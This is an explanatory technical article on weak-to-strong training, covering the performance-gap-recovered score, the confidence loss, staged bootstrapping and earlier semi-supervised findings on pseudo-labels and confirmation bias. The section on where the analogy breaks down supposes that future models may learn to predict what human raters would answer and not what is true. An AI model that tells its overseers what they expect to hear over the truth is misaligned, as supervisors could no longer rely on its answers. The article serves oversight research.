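# Confidence losses and staged bootstrapping in weak-to-strong training

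## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's labels. Researchers use it to study, at small scale, a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They found that the stronger model usually outperforms the weaker one, but does much worse than it would if trained on correct labels.

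The stronger model can learn the weaker model's mistakes along with the task. Burns and colleagues tried two remedies. The confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the strong model's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. Staged bootstrapping trains a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, instead of going directly from weak to strong. Both remedies rely on unchecked predictions. This sometimes corrects the weak labels and sometimes entrenches the strong model's own mistakes, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

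### Why use a weak supervisor at all

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This requires raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced their paper, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

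Researchers cannot yet directly test how well people can supervise a broadly superhuman model. Instead, they use a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Because the tasks have known answers, researchers can measure how well the large model did. They can also choose any pair of models and any task, and the experiments are quick because they need no human raters.

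In 2023, researchers trained strong models on weaker models' labels mostly to prepare for supervising future models smarter than humans. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which uses the same setup, argues that this supervision may soon become a practical problem because models already write so much code.

### The three steps and the score

The procedure has three steps, which later work has largely kept, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes.

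1. Researchers train a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts answers for a second batch of examples that it has not seen, and those predictions become the weak labels.
2. They train a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, and it serves as the upper reference.

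Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained, the largest with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets that they recast as yes/no questions with balanced classes, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half.

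The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student at 60% scores 0 and one at 80% scores 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score, so 55% would give −0.25.

PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one percentage point of noise in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which people would lack when supervising a superhuman model. Researchers can therefore use it to evaluate a training method in experiments, but not to check whether the method worked on a task whose answers nobody knows.

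A high PGR does not necessarily carry over to other models either. In the Anthropic study, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that applying one of the agents' top methods to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

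### Labels, cross-entropy and entropy

A weak supervisor answers a yes/no question with a probability. A soft label keeps that probability, so a label of 0.7 means the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% chance. A hard label rounds the probability to a single class, here 1 for "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks, and for chess they used the move the supervisor rated most likely as the label.

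Training needs a measure of how badly a prediction fits a label, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. Write y for the label and q for the student's probability of "yes". Then, with natural logarithms,

CE(q, y) = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

and training adjusts the student so as to lower the average of this quantity over all examples. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, whatever the label:

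H(q) = −[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

The entropy of a prediction q peaks at 0.69 when q is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. Its formula is the cross-entropy formula with q in place of the label y, so the entropy of a prediction is its cross-entropy with itself.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy, soft label 0.7 | Cross-entropy, hard label 1 | Entropy of the prediction |
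|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When the supervisor's soft label is 0.7, the loss is lowest if the student also predicts 0.7, so training pushes the student to match the supervisor's uncertainty. A hard label instead pushes the student towards certainty, because the loss keeps falling as the student becomes more confident in the labelled answer.

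Now suppose the correct answer is "no", so the supervisor's 0.7 is wrong. A student that answers 0.2 is right, but its loss is 1.19, higher than the 0.61 it would get by copying the supervisor's wrong answer.

### Copying is the objective, yet students often do better

The training objective rewards the student for imitating its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have the same accuracy and a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect plain training on weak labels to produce this result with unlimited data.

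In the original experiments, which used limited data and short training runs, students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size. On the language tasks, plain training recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often over half of it for the largest students. It recovered much less in reward modelling, roughly 10%, and results in chess depended on how far apart the two models were. EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). The student did better on all 21 datasets that left room for a difference. However, EleutherAI's default training already included a version of the confidence term, so this is not a clean test of plain training.

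The student does copy its supervisor's errors, and it does so more as training goes on. In reward modelling, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy measured against the correct answers often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues calculated that stopping at the best moment would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, though they could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

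A flawless student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Under plain training, the student often agreed with its supervisor noticeably more than that, which can only happen if the two share some mistakes.

The shortfall seen in the first experiments persists. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a gap between students trained with weak supervision and models trained on correct labels.

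### The elicitation explanation

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from because pretraining on a very large body of text has already given it internal representations of what makes an answer correct. The weak labels only have to indicate which of the student's many abilities is wanted. Burns and colleagues call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. In their account, the true concept is salient in the student, so a little training brings it out, whereas the supervisor's particular errors are less salient and take longer to learn. EleutherAI compares the effect to a prior belief in statistics: the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior heavily favours the truth.

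In an experiment by Burns and colleagues, training a large model on a weaker model's flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read from its internal activations. They froze the large model and trained a linear classifier on its activations with correct labels, which gave 72% accuracy on average. When they trained the whole model on the weak labels before fitting the classifier with correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

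Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same language tasks, using the confidence loss, and sorted the test questions by whether the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling had answered correctly. Where only the ceiling was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, and it could not have learned those answers from its supervisor. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was still right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge passed from the weak model to the strong one. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline questions anyway, and when the ceiling gets a yes/no question wrong, any student that disagrees with it is right. Still, elicitation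 alone does not seem to fully explain the results. The students also gained most on tasks where they and their supervisors had initially made different mistakes, and this pattern was weaker but still present after a correction for differences in accuracy.

A student can in principle exceed the ceiling, giving a PGR above 1. In the same data, the ceiling models averaged about 86% accuracy, while a student that got right everything that either the ceiling model or the supervisor got right would have reached about 89%.

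If a student beats its supervisor because of knowledge from pretraining, a student without that knowledge should fail to do so. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 471 snapshots that the developers of two open models of about 7 billion parameters had saved during pretraining. Each snapshot learned to judge helpfulness or harmlessness from the labels of a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest snapshots did not beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then their scores levelled off. The design favours this result to some extent, because Yao and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student could draw only on what it had learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a compatible result for a two-layer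 network, showing that a weak supervisor that specialises in one task can bring out the matching pretrained knowledge.

Students may also outperform their supervisors for reasons other than pretrained knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from other theoretical work: the student has greater capacity than its supervisor, it is more heavily regularized (penalized for fitting its data too closely), or its training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Yao and colleagues accept that such effects can occur without any pretraining, and claim only that pretraining is the central mechanism in large language models. The choice of remedy depends partly on which explanation is right. Having students trust their own predictions makes sense if they succeed because they know the task, but those predictions may deserve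 less trust if they succeed because training stopped early.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Burns and colleagues concede two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem they stand for.

Future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more readily than the strong models in these experiments did. They will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, having learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Such a model may represent what a rater would answer as readily as what is true, and predicting the rater's answer is what minimises the training loss. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of small language models. Larger students reproduced their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. That trend may well reverse when the supervisors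 are people.

The second is leakage from pretraining. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, and very probably includes science questions much like those in one of the datasets. Knowledge that people stated outright in that data may be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge, which no one has written down.

Burns and colleagues made one attempt to remove the leakage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor and two DINO models, which had been pretrained on images without class labels, as the students. They trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen DINO model using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, then tested it on another 10,000. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The larger student was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its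 ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was lower, at 0.42. The results show that a student can beat its supervisor on a task whose answers were absent from its pretraining, at least in image classification. The experiment does not address the worry about imitation, because nothing in DINO's pretraining would have made AlexNet's errors easy to predict.

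## What semi-supervised learning found about models that learn from their own predictions

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. The simplest way to use the unlabelled examples is to let the model guess their labels and train it on the guesses. *Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) traces this idea to a pattern recognition machine that Scudder described in 1965. The confidence loss and staged bootstrapping both come from this line of work.

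The experiments below are old, and most used image classifiers far smaller than today's models. Newer systems have surpassed their accuracy, but the experiments still matter because the researchers knew the correct labels and could measure what happens when a model's mistakes feed back into its training.

Most of the methods minimise a loss of the same general form:

total loss = average loss on labelled examples + λ × average of H on unlabelled examples

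Here H is a quantity that requires no label, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in their choice of H.

### Entropy minimization

*Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) adds the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples to the training loss, which pushes those predictions towards 0 or 1.

A confident prediction can still be wrong, so the method relies on the cluster assumption, which holds that examples form groups and that examples in the same group usually share a label. A classifier is undecided near its decision boundary, where its answer changes from "no" to "yes". Every unlabelled example near the boundary adds to the entropy term, so the loss is lowest when the boundary runs through a region with few examples. If such gaps do separate the classes, the unlabelled examples show where the gaps are, and a few true labels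 are enough to identify each group's class.

Schmutz and colleagues built a simple case in which the assumption fails, using data from two classes whose ranges overlapped slightly. An example in the overlap can belong to either class, so the correct prediction is an intermediate probability. A network trained only on the labelled examples learned these probabilities accurately. Networks that also used entropy minimization or pseudo-labels underestimated the probability of one class over part of the range, even though labelled examples were plentiful.

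Grandvalet and Bengio say that lowering λ gives some protection. In a related report from the same year, they describe cases where the unlabelled examples carried no information, and their method ended up ignoring them and did as well as ordinary supervised training. But someone has to choose λ, and Schmutz and colleagues point out that semi-supervised methods have done well partly because of large validation sets, which are extra labelled examples held back for such choices.

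Schmutz and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the same term, computed on the labelled examples:

total loss = average loss on labelled examples + λ × (average H on unlabelled − average H on labelled)

If the labelled examples are chosen at random, the two H terms cancel on average for any fixed model. The corrected loss is then an unbiased estimate of the model's true error, however the data are distributed. When H is entropy, the corrected loss rewards a model for being as confident on unlabelled examples as on labelled ones, and no longer rewards confidence itself.

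### Why hard pseudo-labels have a similar effect

Pseudo-labeling is a simpler method with much the same effect as entropy minimization. In *Pseudo-Label* (2013), Lee trained a network on labelled and unlabelled examples at the same time. For each unlabelled example, Lee used the class the network rated most probable as the true label. The abstract describes this as "in effect equivalent to Entropy Regularization", another name for entropy minimization.

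On a yes/no question, the pseudo-label depends on q, the model's probability of "yes". If q is above 0.5, the pseudo-label is 1 and the cross-entropy is −ln q. If q is below 0.5, the pseudo-label is 0 and the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − q). In both cases the loss is minus the logarithm of the larger of the two probabilities, which is called the min-entropy. The min-entropy is never greater than the Shannon entropy, and both reach zero only when the prediction is certain.

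Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do not trust what you trust* that the two losses differ in how strongly they push an uncertain prediction. A network typically computes the log-odds z = ln(q / (1 − q)) and converts them into the probability q. When q is above 0.5, the derivative with respect to z gives a push towards "yes" of q(1 − q)z for entropy and 1 − q for a hard pseudo-label.

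| Model's probability of "yes" | Push from entropy minimization | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A model that gives one of two classes a probability of 0.51 is practically guessing. Entropy minimization barely moves such a prediction, so the labelled examples can determine it. A hard pseudo-label pushes the prediction nearly fifty times as hard toward whichever class the model slightly favours. Mishra and colleagues argue that this locks in errors early in training and makes them hard to undo.

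Later methods therefore discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold. FixMatch and its successors also take the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and train the network to predict it from a heavily altered copy. In principle, this can correct the network, because its predictions for the two copies may differ. But Mishra and colleagues found that, after some training, the network predicted the same class for both copies of more than 80% of the unlabelled examples in use. The loss on those examples is still the min-entropy.

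### Mixed targets for labels that may be wrong

In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) extended the idea from correct labels to labels that may be wrong, as a weak supervisor's may be. They trained the network on a weighted average of the given label and its own current prediction. They called this "bootstrapping", but it involves only one model and is unrelated to staged bootstrapping.

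With w for the weight on the prediction and y for the given label, the two versions are:

soft target = (1 − w)y + wq

hard target = (1 − w)y + wŷ, where ŷ is q rounded to 0 or 1

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the soft version splits into two familiar parts:

CE(q, soft target) = (1 − w) CE(q, y) + w H(q)

The soft version is equivalent to ordinary training plus entropy minimization, as Reed and colleagues note, but only if training differentiates through the target as well as the prediction. If the software treats the target as a fixed number at each step, the gradient is (1 − w) times the ordinary one, where w is the weight on the model's own prediction, and the soft version corrects nothing. The hard version avoids this problem because it adds a pseudo-label loss to the ordinary loss on the same examples.

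Reed and colleagues tested both versions on three kinds of imperfect label.

- **Handwritten digits.** They chose a fixed rule that swaps digit classes and applied it to a random share of the training images. The hard version did almost as well as a more elaborate model that learned the swapping rule explicitly. The soft version was only slightly better than ordinary training. The best weights were small: 0.2 for hard targets and 0.05 for soft ones.
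- **Facial expressions.** People often disagree about which emotion a face shows. Ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft targets 85.6% and hard targets 86.8%.
- **Finding people in photographs.** The annotations left some people unmarked, so ordinary training penalized the network for finding them. Average precision, a standard score for detection, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft targets and 44.6% with hard ones. An existing trick, which left the network's four most confident detections out of the loss, had already reached 44.1%.

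The large gain in the last experiment came on a problem that suits the method well, because the errors were all omissions and the network had seen many correctly marked people. When Reed and colleagues used the method to detect 200 categories of object, it improved the result by only half a point, from 39.8% to 40.3%. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels risks producing "a delusional agent".

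A small fixed weight w on the model's own prediction mostly delays learning a wrong label. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the label is "yes", and the model's probability of "yes" is 0.1. With w = 0.2, the hard target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so training raises the probability. Once it passes 0.5, the rounded prediction changes to "yes" and the target becomes 1. The model can keep its original answer through indefinite training on that example only if w is above 0.5, but it can then keep a wrong answer just as easily when the label is correct.

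### A separate weight for each example

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, tried to avoid this trade-off by estimating which labels were wrong. Networks usually fit correct labels before random ones, so a mislabelled example tends to have a high loss early in training. After each pass through the data, they fitted two overlapping curves to the distribution of losses, one for correctly labelled examples and one for mislabelled ones. They used these curves to calculate the probability that each example was mislabelled, which became that example's w. The more likely a label was to be wrong, the more weight shifted from it to the network's prediction.

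They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones. The table shows the network's accuracy on correctly labelled images it had not trained on.

| Training target | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Given label only | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| Hard mixed target, w = 0.2 throughout | 68.0% | 25.7% |
| Soft mixed target, separate w for each example | 67.8% | 27.8% |
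| Hard mixed target, separate w for each example | 71.7% | 64.2% |

The fixed weight made almost no difference. The per-example weights largely prevented the collapse late in training, but only with hard targets. Most of the benefit came from preventing that collapse, because ordinary training reached 67.8% when stopped at its best epoch, but finding that epoch requires correct labels. On data without added noise, hard targets with per-example weights ended training at 92.9% accuracy, slightly below the 93.7% for ordinary training.

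A network can learn even when 80% of the labels are random, because the correct label is still by far the most common one in each class. With ten classes, about 28% of the images in a class have the correct label, including about 8% that get it by chance, while each wrong label appears on only about 8%. A network that learns the overall pattern and ignores individual labels will therefore learn the right answer.

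When the network relies heavily on its own predictions, it can also lower its loss by putting every image in the same class. Arazo and colleagues countered this by penalizing the network for predicting some classes more often than others, which assumes that all classes are equally common. With this penalty and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, final accuracy at 80% noise rose to 86.6%. At 90% noise, accuracy with the same combination fell to 9.9%, no better than chance, and they had to modify the method further to recover.

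The method helped much less with the labelling errors that people or automatic systems make in practice. Arazo and colleagues tried it on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs where most wrong labels name a similar-looking garment. They started from a pretrained network, as weak-to-strong training does. The method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training and 72.23% for the best earlier method. The pretrained network fitted the wrong labels within a single pass through the data, so their losses were no longer clearly different from those of correct labels. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to the regularity of the errors and to a low learning rate.

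### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more certain of them, which makes them harder to correct later. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured it in image classifiers trained with a few hundred or a few thousand true labels.

Arazo and colleagues first trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs, then used it to give the remaining images soft pseudo-labels, which they updated after each epoch. They compared this naive version with two remedies. One was mixup, which blends images and their labels in the same proportions. When the network trains on a blend labelled 70% cat and 30% dog, training pushes it less towards certainty in any single answer. The other remedy was a minimum number of labelled images in each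 batch. With 500 true labels among some 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains on average one image with a true label. They raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images more often.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
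| Both remedies | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 4,000 labels the naive version already worked fairly well. With 500 it got more than half the images wrong, which may well be worse than using no pseudo-labels at all. A network that ignored the unlabelled images had an error of 43.64%, though the comparison is rough because that network had extra regularization and a different test set. The two remedies together cut the error by about three quarters. Arazo and colleagues also found that under naive pseudo-labeling, the networks' certainty about the images they got wrong rose sharply during training, and that the remedies kept it lower.

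The two remedies worked less well with 500 labels and a different network architecture, where the error was 29.50% even with both in place. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and varying the images' colours reduced the error to 10.94%.

Confirmation bias can set in abruptly as labels become scarce. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 94.86% with 40 labels, close to what full supervision achieves, but 59.06% with 10. They found a similar threshold in a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2.

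In the toy problem, training corrected few wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 iterations. Wen and colleagues then supplied better pseudo-labels, taken from a clustering of the data, for five epochs at different points in training. These labels helped most at the very start. On CIFAR-10 with 10 labels, giving the network better initial pseudo-labels raised average accuracy from 58% to 68%. Choosing more informative images to label raised it to 77%, and doing both raised it to 83%. The first gain is uncertain because it comes from three runs whose results varied by more than 10 points.

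Pretraining did not replace good initial labels. Wen and colleagues also tested a version of FlexMatch that began with a network pretrained on unlabelled images. With 10 labels, it reached only about 57% accuracy. They suggest that the network's final classifying layer, which was still untrained, produced poor pseudo-labels that quickly destroyed what the network had learned in pretraining.

### Confidence stops being a guide

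Methods that filter pseudo-labels by confidence need confident predictions to be more accurate than less confident ones. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Mishra and colleagues found that FixMatch and two later pseudo-labeling methods were more accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but less well calibrated than a network trained only on the labelled images. With 200 labels, FixMatch got 31.28% of the test images wrong and had a calibration error of 27.77 percentage points. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the network was on average about 96% certain of answers that were right 69% of the time. A confidence threshold cannot remove many errors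 from such a model. With 400 labels the calibration error was 13.45 points, so having fewer labels also made this problem worse.

To limit the overconfidence, Mishra and colleagues penalized the network when its score for the top class exceeded the other scores by too much. With 200 labels, this reduced FixMatch's calibration error to 21.56 points and its error rate to 27.57%. The penalty helped only on images whose lightly and heavily altered copies already received the same prediction. When the predictions differed, the pseudo-label could still correct the network, and penalizing those images too usually made results worse.

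### What changes when the labels come from a weak supervisor

The Noisy Student method (Xie et al., 2020) closely resembles weak-to-strong training in that a teacher network produces pseudo-labels and a student of equal or larger size learns from them. But Noisy Student also trains the student on true labels, while weak-to-strong training does not.

Several of the older safeguards are unavailable without true labels. Nobody can guarantee 16 correctly labelled examples per batch, or use a validation set to choose w and decide when to stop. The correction by Schmutz and colleagues also fails, because it needs one group of examples with trusted labels and another without, and here every example has the same kind of label. If both H terms cover the same examples, they cancel and leave plain training on the weak labels. The weak labels do cover the whole dataset, though, and are right more often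 than not. They can stop a student from drifting into arbitrary answers, but they also pull it towards the supervisor's errors.

A weak supervisor's errors are also systematic, at least in part. Suppose the supervisor gets 30% of yes/no questions wrong. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels are right for every kind of question, and a student that learns the most common answer for each kind will answer all of them correctly. If the supervisor misreads every question that contains a double negative, nearly all the labels for those questions are wrong, and more data labeled the same way only strengthens the wrong pattern. Reed and colleagues' digit experiment does not cover this case, because it swapped labels according to a rule but on randomly chosen images.

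The same difference makes the per-example weights of Arazo and colleagues less effective. Their method treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but once a student has learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistake, the wrong label has a low loss and looks correct. The method can still work if the student learns the true concept first, as Burns and colleagues believe it usually does. The Clothing1M result is a reason for caution, because a pretrained network learned regular errors within one pass.

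Pretraining is the main reason to expect better results from self-training in weak-to-strong training than in the older experiments. Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the first pseudo-labels mattered most, and a large language model has often learned a lot about a task before training on weak labels begins. How much to trust its early predictions depends on the task, and nobody can measure that directly without correct labels.

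Some remedies, such as dropout and soft labels, need no true labels and remain usable. Mixup needs adapting for text, since averaging two sentences word by word does not produce a sentence. The penalty against putting every example in one class requires knowing roughly how common each class is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their yes/no datasets, so they knew the proportions in advance. A person supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to guess the proportions.

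## How the confidence loss works, with the arithmetic

The confidence loss uses a hard mixed target, like the one Reed and colleagues used on noisy image labels, but applies it to a weak supervisor's soft labels. Burns and colleagues also gave the student's own prediction much more weight, up to 0.75, whereas Reed and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits with a weight of 0.2.

### The formula

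Write y for the weak label, q for the student's probability of "yes" and t for a threshold. The student's hardened prediction ŷ is 1 if q is above t, and 0 otherwise. On one example the loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(q, y) + α CE(q, ŷ)

where α is the weight that appeared as w in Reed and colleagues' mixed targets. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the loss in the same form two years later.

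The first term rewards the student for matching the supervisor's weak labels. The second rewards it for becoming more confident in its current prediction, whatever the weak label is. With α = 0 the student trains only on the weak labels, and with α = 1 the labels would affect training only through any influence they have on the threshold.

The two terms combine into one. Writing out both cross-entropies and collecting the logarithms gives

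L = −[(1 − α)y + αŷ] ln q − [(1 − α)(1 − y) + α(1 − ŷ)] ln(1 − q)

The two brackets add up to 1, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with a single mixed target m:

L = CE(q, m), where m = (1 − α)y + αŷ

While ŷ stays the same, the loss is lowest when q equals m. Its gradient with respect to the student's log-odds z is q − m, so training lowers q when it is above m and raises it when it is below m.

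Burns and colleagues increased α linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They planned two passes through the data on the language tasks, so α reached its maximum 40% of the way through the first pass.

Raising α gradually at the start matters because the student's first predictions poorly reflect its capabilities. Burns and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a new two-output layer, initialized with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". At that point the model has no information about what "0" and "1" mean for the task, so a large α from the first step would reinforce whatever answers it happened to give.

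Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on the smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, but they checked results against correct labels many times. Someone training a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to use a value of α chosen on tasks with known answers.

The code that Burns and colleagues released uses a slightly different schedule from the one described above. In the code, α rises gradually to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5. According to the accompanying notes, the code is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, but it gives qualitatively similar results when the gap between the models is large.

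### One weak label, two outcomes

The numbers in this example come from the formula, not from an experiment. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, so the supervisor leans towards "no". Let α be 0.75 and the threshold 0.5.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Hardened prediction | Mixed target | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 | Student moves up, away from the supervisor |
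| 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.075 | Student moves down, past the supervisor |

Plain training would pull both students to 0.3. Under the confidence loss, they start 0.15 apart and end 0.75 apart. The student that agrees with its supervisor ends much more certain than the supervisor.

Plotted against q, the loss has two minima, separated by a peak of 0.69 at q = 0.5. The minimum loss is 0.27 on the "no" side, which the supervisor favors, and 0.46 on the "yes" side. Training moves the student downhill from its current q, so a student at q = 0.6 settles at the "yes" minimum even though the "no" minimum is lower.

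Nothing in the formula depends on whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". The loss keeps the first student from learning a wrong label if the answer is "yes", but if it is "no", the loss makes that student more confident in a mistake that plain training would have corrected.

### When the student can overrule its supervisor

A student above the threshold stays there if its mixed target is also above the threshold:

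(1 − α)y + α > t, or equivalently y > (t − α) / (1 − α)

With t = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the weak label has to be above 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for the student to keep a "yes". The student can therefore keep a "yes" against a supervisor's "no" only when the supervisor has low confidence. At α = 0.5, any soft label above 0 is enough, and at α = 0.75 the student can keep its "yes" even against a label of exactly 0. The thresholds are symmetric for a student that starts with "no", which at α = 0.2 can keep that answer against any label below 0.625.

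Both of Burns and colleagues' settings are therefore in the range where no soft label can reverse the student's answer on a single example once α has reached its maximum. A label can do so only while α is still rising. Solving the condition for α shows that a "yes" becomes safe from reversal once α exceeds (t − y) / (1 − y).

| Weak label | α at which a "yes" becomes safe | Share of training completed, maximum α of 0.75 | Share of training completed, maximum α of 0.5 |
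|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 8% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 12% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 13% | 20% |

Confident weak labels keep their influence longest, which is sensible if the supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy. The timing of α's rise also fits the elicitation account. If the student learns the true concept in the first tenth or so of training and would learn the supervisor's errors only later, α rises at about the right time to preserve the concept and keep the student from learning the errors. On a task where the errors are as easy to learn as the concept, the same schedule preserves the errors.

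This arithmetic treats the prediction on each example as if it could be adjusted independently. In real training, all the examples share the same parameters, so a student can cross the threshold on one question because of what it learned from others. The condition gives the direction in which an example pushes the student's prediction, but the combined effect of other examples may be larger.

Suppose instead that the student cannot tell questions of a certain kind apart and gives them all the same probability. The average loss over those questions has the same formula, with y replaced by their average weak label. The supervisor's random errors then largely cancel out, as they do in plain training. The student's starting side does not cancel, because it is the same for every question in the group. With α at 0.5 or above, a student that starts on the wrong side for the group stays there, even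 if most of the weak labels are right.

### Why Burns and colleagues harden the prediction

Without the rounding, the confidence loss becomes Reed and colleagues' soft mixed target, and its second term is an entropy penalty. EleutherAI tried this version too. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds is

(1 − α)(q − y) − αz·q(1 − q)

For the student at 0.6 with a weak label of 0.3 and α = 0.75, the label term contributes 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.075 to the gradient. The student's log-odds are 0.405, so the entropy term contributes −0.75 × 0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.073. The sum is about +0.002, so the student hardly moves. With the hardened prediction, the gradient is 0.6 − 0.825 = −0.225, which is more than a hundred times as large and in the opposite direction.

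The entropy version still has two minima in this example, but the peak between them is at about 0.605 instead of 0.5. A student at 0.55 would therefore move to the supervisor's answer under the entropy version and keep its own under the hardened one. Under the entropy version, the student also follows a confident supervisor. At α = 0.75, it can keep a "yes" only if the weak label is above roughly 0.13.

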